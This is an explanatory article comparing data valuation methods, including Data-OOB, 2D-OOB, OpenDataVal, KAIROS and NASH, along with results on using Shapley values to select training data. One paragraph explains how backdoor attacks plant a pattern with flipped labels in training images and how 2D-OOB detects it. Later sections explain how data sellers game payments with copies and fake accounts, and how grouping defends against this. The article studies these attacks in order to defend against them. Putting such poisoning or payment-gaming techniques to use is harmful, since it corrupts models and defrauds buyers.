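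Suppose there are ten classes and 5% of the ship photographs are wrongly labelled "not a ship". If the correct labels are spread evenly, each of the other nine labels appears on 10.6% of the ship photographs. "Not a ship" is then the least predictable label for a ship, so Data-OOB correctly gives the mistakes low values. At an error rate of 15%, each correct label appears on only 9.4% of the ship photographs, so the mistake becomes the most predictable label and gets the highest value. The reversal happens where the error rate equals one divided by the number of classes, here 10%.

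Mai and colleagues found almost exactly this on CIFAR-10. They bagged 50 logistic regressions and measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct label gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect label. The AUC was 1.000 at an error rate of 5% and 0.001 at 15%. With twenty classes, the predicted crossover was 5%, and the AUC there was 0.506, no better than guessing.

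Real annotators made fewer mistakes than that, with error rates of 4.0% and 2.3% on two sets of complementary labels collected from people. Data-OOB reached AUCs of 0.965 and 0.869 on these sets, while KNN Shapley ranked nearly all the mistakes above the correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with 5% errors, removing examples with low Data-OOB values raised accuracy from 38.7% to 82.0%, about the same as CAVA, the method that Mai and colleagues designed for such labels. With 10% errors, Data-OOB reached only 11.0%, while CAVA reached 81.4%. The image features in these tests came from a network trained on the true labels, so performance may be worse where no such network exists. A user who doesn't know the error rate also can't tell from the Data-OOB values alone whether the mistakes are at the top or bottom of the ranking.

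### Valuing single cells with 2D-OOB

A low value does not show what is wrong with an example. In a table of people, one row might have a correct age, education and label but an income of −1. *2D-OOB* (Sun, Shen and Kwon, 2024) extended the method to value each cell. Every tree trains on a bootstrap sample of the rows and a random subset of the columns, usually half of them. The value of the cell in row i and column j is the average score on row i of the trees trained without row i but with column j. If trees tend to get a row wrong when they use its income, the income cell gets a low value.

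Sun and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the cells in a fifth of the rows of twelve data sets, then inspected cells starting with those their method valued lowest. The area under the curve of errors found against cells inspected averaged 0.83 for their method, 0.67 for 2D-KNN, an earlier nearest-neighbour method, and 0.5 for random inspection. Their method took 6.8 seconds on average, and 2D-KNN took 27 minutes. Replacing the lowest-valued cells with their true contents steadily improved a logistic regression, so a user can repair a row instead of discarding it.

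They also tested the method on backdoor attacks, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels, so that the model learns to associate the pattern with the wrong class. In this test, the cells with the *highest* values are the suspicious ones, because the pattern makes the false label predictable. Within the poisoned images, 2D-OOB located the pattern with an average AUC of 0.95, against 0.83 for 2D-KNN. The user must already know which images are poisoned and that the suspicious cells are at the top of the ranking instead of the bottom.

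## Which method does best in OpenDataVal and later tests?

Kwon and Zou tested Beta Shapley and Data-OOB in separate papers, with different models and training sets. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compares eleven methods in one open-source Python package, using the same data sets, models and tests. Kwon and Zou are co-authors, and two of the eleven methods are their own. No method did best at everything. Data-OOB was clearly the best at finding wrong labels, but often worse than chance at finding the most useful examples.

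### The four tasks

The comparison uses nine classification data sets: six tables of numbers, two text collections and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each run has 1,000 training examples and 100 validation examples, and the model is usually a logistic regression. Jiang and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times.

In two of the tasks, they corrupted between 5% and 20% of the training examples, by flipping labels in one task and adding random noise to the inputs in the other. They then checked whether the corrupted examples received low values. As in the Data-OOB experiments, they split the values into two clusters and flagged the examples in the lower one.

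The other two tasks start with 20% of the training labels flipped and track accuracy on separate test data. The removal task deletes examples from the full training set, highest-valued first, so accuracy should fall quickly if the values are good. The addition task starts with an empty set and adds examples, lowest-valued first, so accuracy should stay low if the values are good.

Three of the methods have not been described yet. LAVA measures how the distance between the training and validation data changes when one example gets more weight, and it trains no models. AME (average marginal effect) trains models on random subsets and fits a regression that predicts a subset's utility from which examples it contains. DVRL uses reinforcement learning to weight the examples so that the trained model is accurate on the validation set.

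Jiang and colleagues rated every method against random values. In the table, "–" means similar or worse, "+" better and "++" much better.

| Method | Finding wrong labels | Finding noisy inputs | Removing the most valuable | Adding the least valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-OOB | ++ | + | – | ++ |
| Data Shapley | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Beta Shapley | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| KNN Shapley | + | + | ++ | ++ |
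| DVRL | + | – | + | ++ |
| LAVA | – | ++ | + | + |
| AME | – | – | ++ | + |
| Data Banzhaf | – | – | + | + |
| Leave-one-out | – | – | + | + |

### Finding errors

On MiniBooNE, a physics data set, with 20% of the labels flipped, Data-OOB detected the flipped labels with an F1 of 0.65. KNN Shapley came second with 0.53. Random values scored 0.29 because clustering splits them roughly in half, so the lower half contains about half of the flipped labels (a recall of 0.5), and about a fifth of the labels in it are flipped (a precision of 0.2). Data-OOB also led on most of the other data sets and noise levels. It kept its lead when Jiang and colleagues replaced logistic regression with decision trees or support vector machines on four of the data sets.

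LAVA generally did best at finding noisy inputs, by a wide margin, although its scores varied a lot between data sets. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its default measure of distance is especially sensitive to changes in the inputs. LAVA was no better than random at finding wrong labels.

Beta Shapley's lead over Data Shapley largely disappeared in OpenDataVal, and the way OpenDataVal samples subsets may be one reason. It uses Ghorbani and Zou's procedure, adding training examples in random order, and stops each run after ten additions that leave accuracy practically unchanged. With only 100 validation examples, adding a training example often changes no predictions, so many runs probably stop while the subset is still small. In that case, Data Shapley would rarely use the large, noisy subsets that Beta Shapley was designed to give less weight.

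Data Banzhaf's poor ratings may also be partly due to the set-up. The benchmark used 1,000 trained models each for Data Banzhaf, AME and Data-OOB, while Data Shapley and Beta Shapley used at least 300 random orders, which require at least 3,000 models and probably many more. Data Banzhaf values an example by comparing the average accuracy of the roughly 500 models trained with it to that of the 500 trained without it. If accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point across subsets, the difference between these averages has a standard error of about 0.06 points. But if 1,000 examples together raise accuracy by 30 points, their average Data Shapley value is only 0.03 points. Noise can easily hide differences that small, so the benchmark doesn't show how Data Banzhaf would do with a larger budget.

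### Finding the most useful examples

AME, Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and KNN Shapley did best in the removal task. On a data set called fried, deleting the 20% of examples they valued most lowered accuracy to 75% or less. Data-OOB often did worse than random deletion.

This doesn't contradict the removal test in Kwon and Zou's Data-OOB paper. That test deleted the lowest-valued examples first, which checks whether the bottom of the ranking contains harmful data, while OpenDataVal deletes the highest-valued ones first. The rest of the data can often replace an example with a high Data-OOB value.

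If the 200 examples that Data-OOB values most are all correctly labelled, deleting them raises the share of flipped labels from 20% to 25%, while random deletion leaves it at about 20%. Accuracy still often stayed higher after the Data-OOB deletions than after random ones, so the deleted examples must have contributed very little.

AME has the opposite profile. Its regression sets many values to exactly zero, and Jiang and colleagues think this is why AME is poor at picking out bad examples. Data-OOB did best on the addition task, which, like the two detection tasks, mainly tests the bottom of the ranking. Because three of the four tasks test for bad data, counting the plus signs favours methods that are good at cleaning.

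### Running time and a later test

KNN Shapley and LAVA were the fastest methods on most data sets. Data Shapley and Beta Shapley were the slowest, and Data-OOB took about as long as the other methods that train 1,000 models.

Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025) used the OpenDataVal software to test a new method, *KAIROS*, on larger training sets. The method starts from a small set of trusted, clean examples. A training example gets a high value if it is more similar, on average, to the clean examples than to the rest of the training data. Its value falls if its label disagrees with the predictions of a classifier trained on the clean set.

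Zhu and colleagues compared KAIROS with Data-OOB, LAVA, DVRL and KNN Shapley on two image and two text data sets. Three of the data sets had 10,000 training examples and the other had 3,700. They corrupted 20% of the training examples in each and supplied 300 clean ones. KAIROS was best in six of the eight combinations of data set and error type, and second in the other two. Data-OOB remained competitive on wrong labels but not on noisy inputs. Zhu and colleagues also deleted the examples that each method ranked most valuable. Accuracy dropped most when they used KAIROS's rankings, while most of the other methods identified only the low-value examples well.

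The researchers who ran these tests also designed KAIROS, the winning method. They repeated each experiment only five times and left out Data Shapley and Beta Shapley. The set-up also requires clean examples, which Data-OOB does not need, although KAIROS can work with very few. On film reviews with noisy inputs, 77% of the examples in KAIROS's lowest-valued fifth were corrupted when it had 30 clean examples. LAVA needed 9,000 clean examples to reach that level.

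Zhu and colleagues found that Data-OOB took about 100 times as long as KAIROS, LAVA or KNN Shapley on CIFAR-10. They used only 300 validation examples, which keeps KNN Shapley fast. Neither Data-OOB nor KNN Shapley is faster in general, since Kwon and Zou had found Data-OOB faster on tables with only ten features, where trees are quick to train.

### Do high values pick good training sets?

Someone who can train on only part of the data might keep the examples with the highest values. None of OpenDataVal's four tasks directly tests this approach. Wang and colleagues proved in 2024 that Data Shapley values alone can't guarantee a good selection.

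Their proof uses the fact that different utilities can produce the same Data Shapley values. The three-example game, in which examples 1 and 2 are identical, has the same values as a game in which each example covers a different third of the validation set. In the second game, utility is the number of examples divided by three.

| Examples in the training set | Utility if each covers a different third | Utility if 1 and 2 are identical |
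|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 only | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 only | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every example has a Data Shapley value of 1/3 in both games. If the examples cover different thirds, any pair is as good as any other. If examples 1 and 2 are identical, choosing both is no better than choosing one of them, but you can't tell this from the values.

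The two columns differ by 1/3 whenever the set contains exactly one of examples 1 and 2, but this doesn't change the Data Shapley values. Example 1 gains an extra 1/3 if it arrives before example 2 and loses 1/3 if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the random orders, so the changes cancel out. Larger training sets allow many more differences that don't affect the values, because 20 examples have over a million subset utilities but only 20 values.

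Wang and colleagues show that this can affect any comparison. For any list of Data Shapley values and any two different subsets, neither of them empty or the full training set, some utility function with exactly those values makes the first subset at least as good as the second, and another with the same values makes it worse. So in the worst case, a rule that uses only the values does no better than random guessing at picking the better subset.

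An appendix extends the theorem to semivalues whose weights satisfy a condition called the inverse Pascal triangle. The weight of a single subset of size k when there are n examples must equal the sum of the weights for sizes k and k + 1 when there are n + 1 examples. The appendix lists leave-one-out, Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf as meeting this condition. Beta Shapley also meets it, because its weights come from the Beta function, which satisfies B(a, b) = B(a + 1, b) + B(a, b + 1).

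Beta(16,1) does distinguish these two games, since it ranks the copies above example 3 in one and ties all three examples in the other, but its top two are still the copies. It cannot distinguish some other pairs of utilities.

### When selection works

The theorem allows any utility, including many that no real model would produce. Wang and colleagues also prove a positive result for training sets that mix k clean examples with bad ones. If replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers utility, whatever other examples are used, then the clean examples have the k highest Data Shapley values, and no other set of k examples has a higher utility.

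Their experiments, with 200 training examples and logistic regression, fit both results. On data without flipped labels, the highest-valued examples did about as well as an average random subset, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse, but much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When many labels were flipped, the highest-valued examples came close to the best random subset or beat it. Most tests of data valuation, including OpenDataVal's, corrupt the data first, which makes the values look more useful for selection than they would be on clean data.

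Wang and colleagues also offer a way to predict whether selecting data by Data Shapley will work. They fit a simple model in which every example has a fixed weight and utility rises with the sum of the weights. If real utilities followed this model exactly, choosing the examples with the highest Data Shapley values would be optimal. Measuring the fit needs no further training because it can reuse the subset utilities from the Shapley calculation. In tests on noisy versions of each data set, selection tended to work well when the fit was close, but its results were hard to predict when the fit was poor. The fit is less reliable for comparing data from different domains.

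Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, argue that the values are still useful for selection if one doesn't merge them into a single number too early. Their method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value of each training example for each validation example. This takes almost no extra time, since computing accuracy already involves checking each prediction. NASH then looks for a training set with a high total score, where each validation example v contributes

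1 − exp(−λ · s(v)).

Here s(v) is the sum of the chosen examples' values for v, and λ is a positive constant. The score rises quickly at first and then levels off, so choosing more examples that help with a validation example adds little once the model probably gets it right. NASH builds the set one example at a time, adding the one that raises the total most.

In the game with two identical examples, each copy has a value of 1/2 for part A and 1/2 for part B, while example 3 has a value of 1 for part C. NASH first picks one of the copies. The other copy would then add less than example 3 for any λ, so NASH picks example 3 next, and the two selected examples cover everything.

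Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small tables with 200 training examples and on fine-tuning two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, with a few thousand examples. In the main tests, NASH beat Data Shapley and random selection at every size, with or without added label noise. It took 53.4 seconds to pick 10,000 examples out of 20,000 once the Shapley values were known. They judged the results by accuracy on the validation set, which NASH is designed to maximize, so the gains on new data may be smaller.

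NASH also improved selection with Beta Shapley. Versions that favour small subsets, such as Beta(4,1), sometimes did better when choosing very few examples, but Data Shapley worked best with NASH overall.

### What the benchmark leaves out

OpenDataVal's public leaderboard opened in 2023 with a single task, finding wrong labels, which favored Data-OOB because it excels at that task. The benchmark also ranks 1,000 individual examples at a time, which is small by the standards of language-model training. OpenDataArena (2025) compares whole data sets for training language models.

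Jiang and colleagues list other gaps. Real data often contain duplicates or codes such as −9999 for missing values. Duplicates can keep Data-OOB from detecting wrong labels. Data may also arrive in sequence, with earlier records affecting later ones, as in forecasting. KAIROS can update its values when new data arrive, but these updates don't account for the effect of one record on the next. On 100 batches of 100 images, KAIROS was 50 times faster than LAVA and 28 times faster than KNN Shapley, which both had to recompute their values from scratch with each batch.

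Another gap concerns sellers who change their data to earn more. Suppose one person sells example 1 and another sells example 3 from the three-example game. Data Shapley and Beta(16,1) both give the first seller 2/3 and the second 1/3. If the first seller also submits a copy under another name, the total for the two accounts stays at 2/3 under Data Shapley but rises to 1.25 under Beta(16,1). Even if the buyer scales all payments to add up to 1, the first seller's share under Beta(16,1) rises from 67% to 79%.

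Data Shapley has its own weakness, because a seller can collect more by splitting their data between accounts. Burnat and Davidson (2026) illustrate this in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* with two sellers whose data are worthless separately and worth 1 together. Each seller gets 1/2. If one seller splits their data between two accounts, and all three accounts are needed to create any value, each account gets 1/3 and that seller collects 2/3. No payment rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and make such splitting unprofitable.

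They propose grouping copies and near-copies, counting each group once and computing the semivalue over groups instead of accounts. They tested this with eight sellers who had 60 examples each, one of whom cheated by using three accounts. The table gives the cheating seller's total payment as a multiple of what that seller would have earned honestly.

| Method | Splitting data across accounts | Splitting and copying data |
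|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Beta(2,2) | 1.41 | 1.48 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley over groups of similar examples | 1.61 | 0.96 |

Grouping removed the profit from copying but not from splitting. When a seller splits distinct examples across accounts, nothing in the data links those accounts, so the buyer needs other evidence of who owns them. When the buyer knew exactly who owned each account, the multiple for splitting fell to 1.00.

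The buyer must also decide how similar two examples have to be to count as copies. With a loose threshold, the method merged data from unrelated sellers and raised the profit from splitting to 1.84. On CIFAR-10 photographs, similarity thresholds of 0.90 or higher stopped sellers from profiting from near-copies, but on news articles the threshold had to be 0.90 or lower.
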